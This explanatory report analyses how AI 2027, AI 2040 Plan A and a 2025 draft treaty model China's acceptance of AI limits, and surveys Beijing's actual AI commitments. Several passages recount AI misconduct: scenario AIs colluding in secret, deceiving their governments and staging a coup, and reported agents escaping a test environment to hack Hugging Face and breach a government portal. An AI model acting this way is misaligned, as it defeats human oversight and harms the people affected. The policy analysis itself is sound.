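# How Western AI scenarios model Beijing's willingness to accept limits on AI

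## The scenarios and the question they must answer about Beijing

AI scenarios are stories about how artificial intelligence, and the world's response to it, could develop over the coming years. Several of the best known in English come from American research groups, which treat the governments of the United States and China as the two whose choices matter most. In some of these scenarios, the two governments sign an agreement that limits what AI each may build, train or use. An author who includes such an agreement has to decide why China's leaders would sign it and why they would expect the Americans to keep it.

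### Forecasts, recommendations and draft agreements

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story that its authors offer as a plausible course of events. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), published on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The five authors, who include the blogger Scott Alexander, thought that very few people had described any plausible path to superhuman AI, and they wanted to describe one in concrete detail. They started from the present, asked "what would happen next", and wrote a few months at a time until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. The first ending they settled on is a race between the United States and China that turns out badly. They later added a more hopeful branch that starts from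 roughly the same premises. They concede that much of the story is guesswork, but it has had prominent readers, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look*, a news report of July 2026.

In a story of this kind, each period builds on the one before, so a guess about Beijing affects later events. In the story, China's leader orders the country's AI companies to pool their research in mid-2026 and has a secure site built for their computers. Some months later, American cyberattacks on the Chinese programme do little damage because much of China's computing has by then moved to that site, so a reader who doubts the order must also doubt that the attacks would fail.

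A recommendation scenario has the same form, but it shows what its writers think should happen, which may be far from what they expect. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a recommendation scenario that appeared in July 2026. In the story, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if left alone, but an agreement between Washington and Beijing delays it to 2040. Its six writers include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who had both worked on the earlier forecast. In an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo explained why they wrote a story instead of an ordinary policy paper. He said many ambitious plans prove unworkable once somebody works through what carrying them out would involve, and writing a plan as a dated narrative forces its writers to do that work. He calls this "scenario scrutiny".

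Such a story still contains many predictions. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said that readers should take everything in Plan A except the key recommendations as a prediction. The predictions describe what he and his co-authors think would happen if governments adopted those recommendations. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, made the distinction by country in *Introducing Plan A*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals "have to behave in believable ways". On that reading, China's acceptance of the deal is a forecast, and readers can judge it as one.

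The distinction is less clear than Alexander makes it. The deal itself is the central recommendation, and the AI Futures Project credits the delay to decisive action by both governments. The project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, but that figure doesn't isolate the chance that China agrees, because it also covers American reluctance. When pressed, Kokotajlo guessed that the United States was less likely than China to end up wanting a deal.

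A policy argument can contain a prediction about China without telling a story. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty with a commentary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the most dangerous AI development, possibly for decades. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist, and offer the text so that governments have something ready if they change their minds. The commentary makes some forecasts, for instance that other countries will join once they understand the risks better. It says mainly that China's strategic interests need accommodating,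 and China gets a founding seat on the agreement's governing council. The paper does not have to depict Chinese leaders deciding to take that seat. A critic can therefore test the treaty's technical provisions while leaving the Chinese motive open, which is much harder to do with a story that assigns dates to events.

Other scenario writers do not commit to one course of events. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, combines six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures for policymakers to plan against. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its five core scenarios from two variables, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of AI development, and gave each scenario two endings. Writers who work this way can include futures with and without cooperation, and need not say which one Beijing would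 choose.

### Why a deal needs a Chinese motive

Writers who want a slowdown include China in their plans because they think an American pause alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A recommendation to Washington can assume that Washington will follow it, but it has to explain China's response with reasons that Chinese leaders could hold. American writers who look for those reasons by asking what they would want in the same position risk mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that foreign decision-makers reason as the analyst would.

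Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, grants that both countries could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI or military instability. He argues that they would still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sees the most advanced research and who inspects computing sites with links to the military. This seems right as far as it goes. Fear gives a government a reason to want some agreement, but the scenarios require it to accept a particular one.

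Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably do not want a deal at present. Any scenario in which they sign one within a few years must therefore include both a motive and an event or discovery that changes their minds.

### What the agreements would restrict

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Kokotajlo's definition on the Lawfare podcast is a little stronger, requiring AI to be better than the best humans at everything, and faster and cheaper too. No such system exists. The scenarios predict that AI systems will take over AI research, with each generation helping to build the next one more quickly, and that superintelligence will therefore arrive soon. They call this burst of progress an intelligence explosion, and preventing it is the first aim of both Plan A and the draft treaty.

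Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This happened on a small scale in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo ranks loss of control first on his list of dangers, which also includes war between the great powers and terrorists armed with bioweapons. Chinese statements may therefore reflect serious concern about AI risk but refer to another danger on that list.

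Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. They measure a training run's compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of that amount, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, so this ceiling would have ruled out a model that China already has.

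The compute gap is the difference between the computing power available to American developers and to Chinese ones. *AI 2027* projected in April 2025 that China would hold about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026, from smuggled chips, older chips it could legally buy, and chips made in its own factories.

Export controls are one cause of the gap. These American and allied rules restrict China's purchases of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They already constrain Chinese AI, but Beijing never agreed to them, so its reaction to them is poor evidence of how it would treat limits it had negotiated.

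Verification means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. AI is easier to check than most software because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive chips, and most of those chips sit in very large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Under the draft treaty, governments would first locate existing chips through customer records, intelligence work and inspections. They would then track every new chip from the factory and, outside monitored sites, forbid any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running finished ones for customers. Plan A proposes its own version, designed to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that the search could find 98.5% of existing chips,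 and the plan assumes that each side hides the rest.

### Who answers for Beijing, and what the stories assume

China has a party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and the party ranks above the state. The General Secretary heads the Chinese Communist Party; Xi Jinping has held the post since 2012. The Politburo is the party's committee of senior leaders, with about two dozen members at full strength and a smaller standing committee at its centre. On the state side, the premier leads the State Council, which acts as the cabinet and directs the ministries. In August 2025 the State Council issued the "AI Plus" plan, which ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* describes as a high-level roadmap for ministries and departments to implement. The Foreign Ministry, which is under the State Council, conducts negotiations and explains Chinese positions abroad. Foreign readers will see its statements more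 often than the Politburo's, but its statements reveal less about what the top leaders have decided.

Between the American offer and the Chinese signature, the scenarios rely on six assumptions:

- China has a national project, or will soon create one: a state-run programme that pools its leading researchers and chips under one command.
- A single person decides, so that persuading the General Secretary is enough.
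- China's leaders fear advanced AI, or will come to fear it, for much the same reasons as the scenarios' authors.
- A country that sees itself falling behind becomes readier to bargain.
- Some price exists that Beijing would accept and Washington would pay.
- Beijing would trust the verification and open its own data centres to foreign inspectors.

A scenario need not rely equally on fear, weakness, the terms of the deal and verification. Kokotajlo treats fear and weakness as separate motives and thinks China might sign for either reason. Terms and verification matter whatever the motive, because a government with a strong reason to sign could still refuse bad terms or a treaty it believed the other side would evade.

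Official documents are the most accessible evidence on several of these points. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University collection on the Five-Year Plan that runs to 2030, examines the plan's technological targets and the tools the government is likely to use to reach them. Such documents show what leaders want officials to work towards, but they are less useful for judging what those leaders would concede in a private negotiation. China's conduct, such as the texts it has signed and the proposals it has turned down, is harder to fake, but no government has yet offered it anything like Plan A.

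The structure of China's AI industry is relevant to the idea of a national project. In written testimony to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan describes DeepSeek and Moonshot AI developing different techniques to save compute, and a third company, Z.ai, adopting DeepSeek's. The industry looks like separate firms that borrow from one another, although a state with China's powers could reorganise it faster than most states could. Chinese scholars and think tanks provide evidence of which arguments people near the government consider worth making, but they write under censorship, and their views may not reach the people who decide.

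The scenario writers have also run war games, in which players take the parts of governments and companies. Kokotajlo counts about 100 of them. In several, the American and Chinese players agreed to shut AI down together, but usually too late, after a superintelligent system had gone out of control. The games help find steps that a written plan has skipped. They are weak evidence about Beijing unless the people playing China know how its leaders think, and Kokotajlo says only that he has played them with "various people".

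## What the scenarios have Beijing do, and the reasons they give

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* both show China's leaders making decisions. In both, Beijing comes to want limits largely because it is losing the race to the United States. Fear of the technology itself comes late in *AI 2027* and plays a small part, but in *AI 2040* it is from the start one of China's reasons for accepting the deal.

### How China turns to a treaty in *AI 2027*

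In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China's leader is at first reluctant to compete in AI. He has long wanted to build up physical manufacturing, and he distrusts software companies. In mid-2026, hawks in the party warn him that China can no longer ignore the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He gives in and orders AI companies to pool their research. Over the next year, their best researchers join a collective under DeepCent, a fictional stand-in for real companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and most of China's new AI chips go to its secure site.

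Nobody in the story suggests a deal at this stage. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. Some party members talk about catching up by blockading or invading Taiwan, which would remove the West's advantage in chips. The intelligence agencies plan to steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, the numbers it learned in training, so that China can run its own copy. The agencies may get only one chance, because OpenBrain would tighten its security after a theft. The leadership therefore waits for a better model, and in February 2027 it orders the theft of one called Agent-2. The White House retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

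By August 2027, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research. Its algorithms improve 25 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, compared with ten times as fast at China's DeepCent. American companies hold 70% of the world's AI-relevant compute and China holds 10%. Washington has tightened its export controls and caught China's last spy at OpenBrain. The doves in Beijing want to try harder to steal OpenBrain's newer models, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre. The hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain China's interest in limits in one sentence: its "fear of losing the race" gives it "a natural interest in an arms control treaty", but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

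In AI 2027, China starts asking for a treaty after DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain has shrunk from six months to two over the past year. AI 2027 does not comment on this timing. The likeliest explanation is that each month of lag now matters far more, because OpenBrain's work on algorithms is moving at 25 times the normal speed, and a month of it is worth about two years of unaided human work. China has also run out of other ways to catch up, since its spy is gone and the new export controls will probably widen the gap. On this account, a country bargains when it expects to fall further behind and can do little about it, which is a narrower claim than saying that weak countries bargain.

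Neither Chinese faction argues in August that AI is dangerous in itself. In Washington that month, a small group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue, and diplomats ask whether the two countries could halt research if somebody found evidence of one. The debate in Beijing includes nothing similar. Both the doves and the hawks want to win, but the doves prefer theft to war. The scenario attributes interest in a treaty to "China" as a whole, and neither faction argues for one.

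In AI 2027, a whistleblower reveals in October that OpenBrain's researchers suspect their newest system, Agent-4, of working against them. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause. China, India, Israel and Russia join them. AI 2027 gives no reason for China's decision. China could be alarmed about Agent-4, or it could be trying to slow down the United States, which is ahead in AI. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, because the scenario mentions just beforehand that Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have been trying for years to turn the American public against AI.

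### What Beijing does in the two endings

The committee that oversees OpenBrain then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story divides according to the result.

In the race ending, the Americans carry on. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind, and the General Secretary has two reasons to want a slowdown. He understands that sufficiently advanced AI would let the United States bring down his government easily. "Chinese safetyists" have also shown him a case for misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, and it has left him "genuinely scared". He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty that pauses development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the American president why he would stop while he is winning, and he turns the offer down.

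This is the only passage in which the General Secretary fears the technology as well as the country that leads in it. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say who the safetyists are, how they reached him or what he offered. The safetyists were absent from the August debate, yet within three months they have changed his mind. A leader could change his mind that fast in a crisis, but readers learn only that somebody made a convincing case, not what would persuade Beijing. It is also hard to tell how much his fear of the technology matters, because he already has another strong reason to want a pause.

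In this ending, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029, but it is poor evidence about Chinese preferences. By then superintelligent systems advise both governments, and each side's AI has told its military that the other side is building terrifying new weapons. The AIs propose the terms as cover for a bargain with each other, and the AI system this bargain produces kills nearly everyone in 2030.

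In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds with safer systems. It loses its lead during the delay, and by December 2027 the American and Chinese systems are about equally capable. But the president has moved the computing power of five other American companies to OpenBrain, which now has five times as much as DeepCent. China fears that the Americans will build a lead it can never close. It wants both sides to slow down, and it considers going to war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but the two governments choose none of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the main obstacle as political. Neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither is convinced that monitoring would catch the other cheating.

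In this scenario, being behind makes China's leaders want a treaty, but without one it also makes them take more risks and distrust American warnings, and both reactions are plausible. In January 2028 DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned, as Agent-4 was, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. The party leadership "succumbs to wishful thinking" and orders a quick fix that seems likely to work. In June American diplomats say they can prove that DeepCent's newest model is untrustworthy if China lets them examine its weights, and China's leaders refuse because they suspect a trick.

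In July 2028 the two countries' AIs secretly agree to divide the future between themselves, and the Chinese system betrays its own government in doing so. The AIs then write a public treaty that gives each country nearly everything it wants. China's leaders sign because the AIs convince them that verification will work and because the speed of events alarms them. In 2030 a coup that the AIs have planned removes the party from power.

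Beijing is more willing to negotiate than Washington throughout *AI 2027*. American diplomats do not follow up on the August overtures, and the president rejects the November concessions. In December China wants a slowdown, but pride and distrust on both sides prevent one. This fits Kokotajlo's later guess that the United States is less likely than China to end up wanting a deal. Because no Chinese leader in the story has to answer a serious American offer while people still control the negotiations, *AI 2027* shows more about what its authors think would make Beijing ask for limits than about which limits Beijing would accept.

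### Why China says yes in Plan A

*AI 2040* includes the offer missing from *AI 2027*. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming advances convinces Washington that it cannot control events while the race continues. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, calls these advances "Mythos moments", after an Anthropic model. The American president proposes a joint regulatory regime, and China agrees. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, say the resulting delay gives researchers a decade to learn, cautiously, how to make AI safe.

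Alexander gives two reasons for China's agreement. The first is that its leaders worry, much as Americans do, that events are moving too fast, that AI is disrupting society, and that nobody can rule out a catastrophe for humanity. The second is that China is losing the AI race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. He presents the post as his own opinion, which the AI Futures Project has not officially endorsed, but the scenario's text supports the second reason. In it, the project calls China an actor "in whom power would not concentrate by default". In 2029 the United States leads in AI, its much larger supply of compute will widen that lead, and "the more powerful AI gets, the scarier it will be to fall behind".

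The argument is that an advantage in compute produces better AI, which speeds up the research that leads to the next generation, so the gap widens until the leading country dominates the other militarily and politically. If Beijing believes this, it will compare the deal with a future in which the United States can dictate terms, rather than with its present position, and a tie is better than that future. The argument works only if Beijing believes every step, whether or not it is true. One of the scenario's authors accepts, in a reply to a critic, that Beijing's motive would be much weaker if China caught up or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal.

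Alexander's two reasons also support different deals. A government that only feared AI might accept a freeze at the current gap, which would keep the leader ahead. One that only feared losing would want a parity deal, which lets the trailing side catch up, but it would have no particular reason to care how dangerous the permitted AI was. Plan A combines parity with caution, so China would need both motives to accept it. According to Friedman, the plan gives China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the technological frontier.

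Later in the story, in the early 2030s, both governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may be, and they raise it at the same time and rate. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models under that ceiling, in data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. In the mid-2030s, both governments pause at systems that match the most gifted humans.

They also confine AI-driven economic growth to special zones that all parties monitor. Alexander explains why the tie has to cover the economy as well as AI. If the two economies started level and the American one grew by 150% a year while the Chinese one grew by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times larger after ten years and could easily crush its rival. This would give a Chinese leader who signed to avoid domination a strong reason to accept the zones. Limits on AI training alone would not protect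 Beijing for long if the Americans made better use of the AI that both sides were allowed to have.

Around 2040, once everyone is confident that AI systems share human aims, governments hand them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. China's paramount leader would still make everyday decisions, but an AI could refuse an unjustified order to launch missiles. This is a much larger surrender of sovereignty than admitting inspectors. Alexander argues that it removes the danger of people breaking the deal or starting a nuclear war, a reason that applies to every government. He doesn't explain why the Chinese Communist Party in particular, which insists on its command of the armed forces, would agree.

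### How Xi settles a dispute in 2031

The AI Futures Project gives an example of how the two governments would handle a disagreement after signing the deal. In 2031, with Xi Jinping still in office, a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let an AI system learn on the job from small amounts of data. Companies and nonprofits around the world soon hear of it, because the deal requires research to be public. The technique could be very lucrative, but it could also undermine the safety checks, which depend on studying a model before its release and would miss anything it learned afterwards. Chinese regulators think it is acceptable, while American regulators and independent risk assessors want to ban it. The American president calls Xi, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

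In this scenario, shared worry about the danger is half of China's reason for signing, but the Chinese officials who know the subject do not share the American view of it. Xi overrules them after a call with a foreign president. He also gives up an advance by a Chinese company, and in return the Americans give up the same technique, which they wanted to ban anyway. He might do this to save a deal he values for other reasons, but the scenario does not include this explanation.

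*Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the scenario on an online forum, uses the same episode to argue that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. Plan A's background threat is what its authors call mutually assured compute destruction, in which either country can destroy the other's computing power if it is willing to lose its own. The critic thinks a government would want to know before signing how the two sides would resolve a disagreement without going that far. One of the scenario's authors replies that the team debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He believes even this loose arrangement would improve on the present situation.

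He may be right about that, but the critic questions whether governments would sign. To an official in Beijing, the danger from a future AI is diffuse and uncertain, while giving Washington a means to cripple China's economy is a concrete danger. The critic imagines that official worrying that an unstable American president might use it for reasons unrelated to AI. The comparison with nuclear deterrence does not help much, because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI system is running out of control. An enforced tie is attractive to Beijing only if Beijing thinks Washington will enforce it for the stated purpose.

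A commenter on the review raised another objection, about Plan A's protections for ordinary users. Under the plan, some AI services would have to operate without storing what people type into them. The commenter asked why China would agree to this when it could propose the same deal without those protections. China's fear of losing doesn't explain why it would accept them. The author who replied to the review said that Plan A would still be better than the alternatives if its details changed, and he asked for suggestions on how to stop governments from becoming more authoritarian. So if Beijing rejected the privacy rules, the core of the deal could survive, though in a form its authors like less.

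### How likely the authors think it is, and how long it would last

The AI Futures Project may still change its 5–20% estimate for Plan A, because it has kept revising the scenario. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* notes corrections and updates as late as 23 September 2026.

Even if China signed, *AI 2040 Plan A* does not count on it to stay in the deal indefinitely. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists seven possible failures, starting with the collapse of the initial treaty. Alexander calls a breakdown the biggest risk of going too slowly and compares Plan A with earlier arms control agreements. The START and New START treaties between Washington and Moscow restrained nuclear arsenals for a few decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and New START expired in 2026. By his count, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

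Plan A assumes that each side hides some chips, which also limits how long the deal can safely run. Plan A calculates that a secret Chinese project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. For these reasons, it calls for the two governments to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two. In Plan A, Beijing signs because it prefers a tie to defeat, then works in secret to get ahead. A government that joined mainly because it was behind would still have every reason to keep trying.

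### Approaches with no Chinese turning point

The November 2025 draft treaty leaves China's motive open and lists expected drawbacks, including the loss of America's lead in AI, leaks of sensitive information through verification, and losses for industry and financial markets. The loss of America's lead would benefit Beijing, because the treaty's ceiling on training is so low that American companies would have little use for their extra compute. The treaty therefore offers China near parity, as Plan A does. Unlike Plan A, it leaves both countries at a standstill, possibly for decades, so China would give up any hope of reaching the frontier first.

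The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios differ in the conditions Beijing would face. In one where progress is gradual, AI companies have used up the high-quality data on the internet, synthetic data has been disappointing, and AI agents still lose track of long tasks and make basic errors. If AI developed like this, a lead of a few months would be worth little, and a Chinese leader would have much less reason to give something up to secure a tie. In both *AI 2027* and Plan A, China's motive for a deal depends on rapid progress, as does the danger the deal is supposed to prevent.

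Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a reposted essay on American strategy, treats China's intentions as a variable. At one extreme, Beijing races to the frontier and pays for enormous training runs and competing laboratories. At the other, it concentrates on spreading AI across the economy and occasionally produces a large model to signal progress and keep the Americans focused on the frontier. The essay allows that Chinese institutions may pursue different strategies, but assumes their combined behaviour will roughly match one of these extremes.

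If Beijing is not racing, it mostly lacks the motive the two stories give it, which is fear of losing the race. The effect on a deal is harder to predict. China would give up little by accepting limits on the largest training runs, so it might agree to them without asking for much in return. But it would also have less reason to accept foreign auditors or offer concessions, and it might be content to let the Americans bear the expense and risk of going first.

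| Scenario or draft | Who decides for China | Motive | Position in the race | Price | Inspection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, August 2027 | "China"; no faction speaks for a treaty | Fear of losing the race | Two months behind, with 10% of world compute | None stated | Only American diplomats discuss monitoring | Overtures lead nowhere |
| *AI 2027*, race ending, November 2027 | The General Secretary | Fear of regime change and of misaligned AI | Three months behind | China offers unnamed concessions | None described | The American president refuses |
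| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Party leaders, later on their AI's advice | Fear of a lead that China can never close | Level in capability, with a fifth of OpenBrain's compute | None stated in 2027; in 2028 nearly everything each side wants | Both sides doubt it in 2027; in 2028 the AIs vouch for it | No deal in 2027; the AIs write a treaty in 2028; the party falls in 2030 |
| Plan A | "China" signs; Xi settles a dispute in 2031 | Worries like America's, and a tie in place of defeat | Behind in both AI and compute in 2029 | Shared research, a common ceiling and time to catch up | Each side audits the other's data centres | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 |
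| Draft treaty of 2025 | Not specified | Shared danger, with China's strategic interests accommodated | About six months behind | A founding seat and the end of America's lead | Chip tracking and inspectors | A text for governments to adopt, with no predicted outcome |

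## Kinds of limits, and which of them Beijing has accepted

Plan A and the 2025 draft treaty would both have China cap its own AI development and admit foreign inspectors. Most of what governments call cooperation on AI involves much less. A government can sign a declaration about the dangers of AI without changing anything it does, so the claim that Beijing is "willing to accept limits" means little unless it specifies the limits.

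### A ladder of commitments

The possible commitments run roughly from the least constraining to the most:

- Joint declarations, in which governments agree that a danger exists or that AI should be safe.
- Talks, in which officials meet to exchange views.
- Incident notification, in which each government warns the other when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm.
- A ban on one use, such as letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.
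- Rules on testing, under which developers must check a model for dangerous abilities before they release it.
- Caps on training or chips, which hold down what a country can build.
- Inspection, in which outsiders check that a country is keeping its promises.

Declarations, talks and notification are not strictly limits, because a state that accepts them can still build, train and use whatever it likes. The order is approximate, since notification could be harder for a government to accept than a ban on something it never meant to do. It would have to tell a rival about its own companies' failures.

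By the end of November 2026, China had signed several declarations, held talks with the United States, agreed in principle to an incident channel and endorsed human control over one use of AI.

### Declarations China has signed and declined

In November 2023, at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also named "unintended issues of control" among the risks, which is close to what the scenario writers mean by loss of control. They promised to cooperate on research and policy but did not commit to any restrictions.

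China's record since then is mixed. It sent a delegation to the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement, which looked ahead to shared thresholds for severe risk. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. At the United Nations in 2024, Washington and Beijing each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI. China may be more comfortable with broad principles than with thresholds, although the Seoul statement is only one case.

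China has signed less on military AI. In February 2023, China and the United States both backed a general call for responsible military use at a conference in The Hague, but China has not endorsed the political declaration on military AI that Washington launched there. At the next conference in the series, in September 2024, about 60 countries supported a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. The United States and China both declined to sign the text from the February 2026 meeting in Spain.

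China has also said since 2018 that it supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks on such weapons, its diplomats defined the unacceptable kind very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon would have to operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few weapons that an army would want to buy fit that description, so a government would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on these terms.

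### Talks in Geneva and Beijing

When Joe Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In their statements, both governments described the discussion as constructive. The United States also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology.

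American accounts of what went wrong largely agree. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, recalls that Washington sent technical experts, who set out the risks the two countries shared, while Beijing sent diplomats, who complained about export controls on chips. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes the two delegations the same way and concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations.

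McGuire goes further and infers from the episode that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. China's own account confirms that its delegates protested about the restrictions, but a protest does not show that they had no interest in safety. The American delegates used the same meeting to criticise China. McGuire's reading of Geneva also supports the much tighter export controls he favours. Singer believed that by May 2026 Chinese concern had become more substantial. He cited the Shanghai AI Lab, which had developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered similar to his company's.

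According to McGuire, the Geneva talks were still the only official dialogue of their kind when Donald Trump prepared to visit Beijing in May 2026. AI returned to the agenda during his visit, from 13 to 15 May. SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that China had confirmed a formal dialogue and that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Two rivals can discuss the dangers of other people misusing AI without either admitting that its own programme is unsafe.

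Two assessments of the summit praised its agreement to talk. The AI governance centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai judged that the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counted the start of institution-building among the summit's "profound yet less eye-catching achievements".

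### Human control of nuclear weapons

China came closest to accepting a limit on AI with the United States on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House reported that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's own summary of the meeting made the same point.

The wording covers the decision to use a weapon but leaves both militaries free to use AI in early-warning systems, in choosing targets or in advising the people who decide. The leaders set out no way to check compliance, and neither had to give up anything his country was known to be doing. The September 2024 blueprint, which China had declined to support two months earlier, also called for human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. So China accepted at least one idea from a long multilateral text it had refused to sign, and Beijing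 may have found a short statement with Washington easier to accept.

McGuire calls the nuclear understanding sensible but doubts that it is a model for harder agreements. He thinks China is far less likely to accept limits on how it develops AI. He argues that nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one" even among military uses, because there is no other military capability in which the two governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. American officials made a claim in November 2026 that, if accurate, would count against this last point.

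### The September 2026 agreement and its two names

The incident channel seems to have been an American idea. At talks the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Both sides spoke well of the talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. CNA reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's assessment in *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

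The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. Late the next day, the White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whose purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange to take place by November. The two countries had also agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

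According to the American text, the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Trump uses this term for AI in general, including current systems, so it does not mean that the forum the governments set up is about machines that surpass human beings. The Chinese government's statement of 26 September, reported by Reuters, calls the same forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the new term but did not adopt it.

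Both texts describe a dialogue, so the difference in name doesn't affect what either country may build. But it shows that an American fact sheet can overstate what China has agreed to, even on vocabulary. Chinese officials kept using their own term in November, when they published their account of the next summit. In it, Xi speaks of *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, and only Trump speaks of *chaoji zhineng*, super intelligence.

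Neither side has gone much beyond exchanging views and warnings, and on this occasion it was the American government that ruled out going further. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### What an incident channel would require

The White House did not define what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each government would have to tell the other. Without an agreed rule for when to use the channel, each side can stay silent about incidents that embarrass it.

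Several American specialists told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, what was missing. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China's technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan, whose testimony on Chinese AI companies is discussed earlier in this report, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said both leaders should be told quickly of a threat to nuclear command systems.

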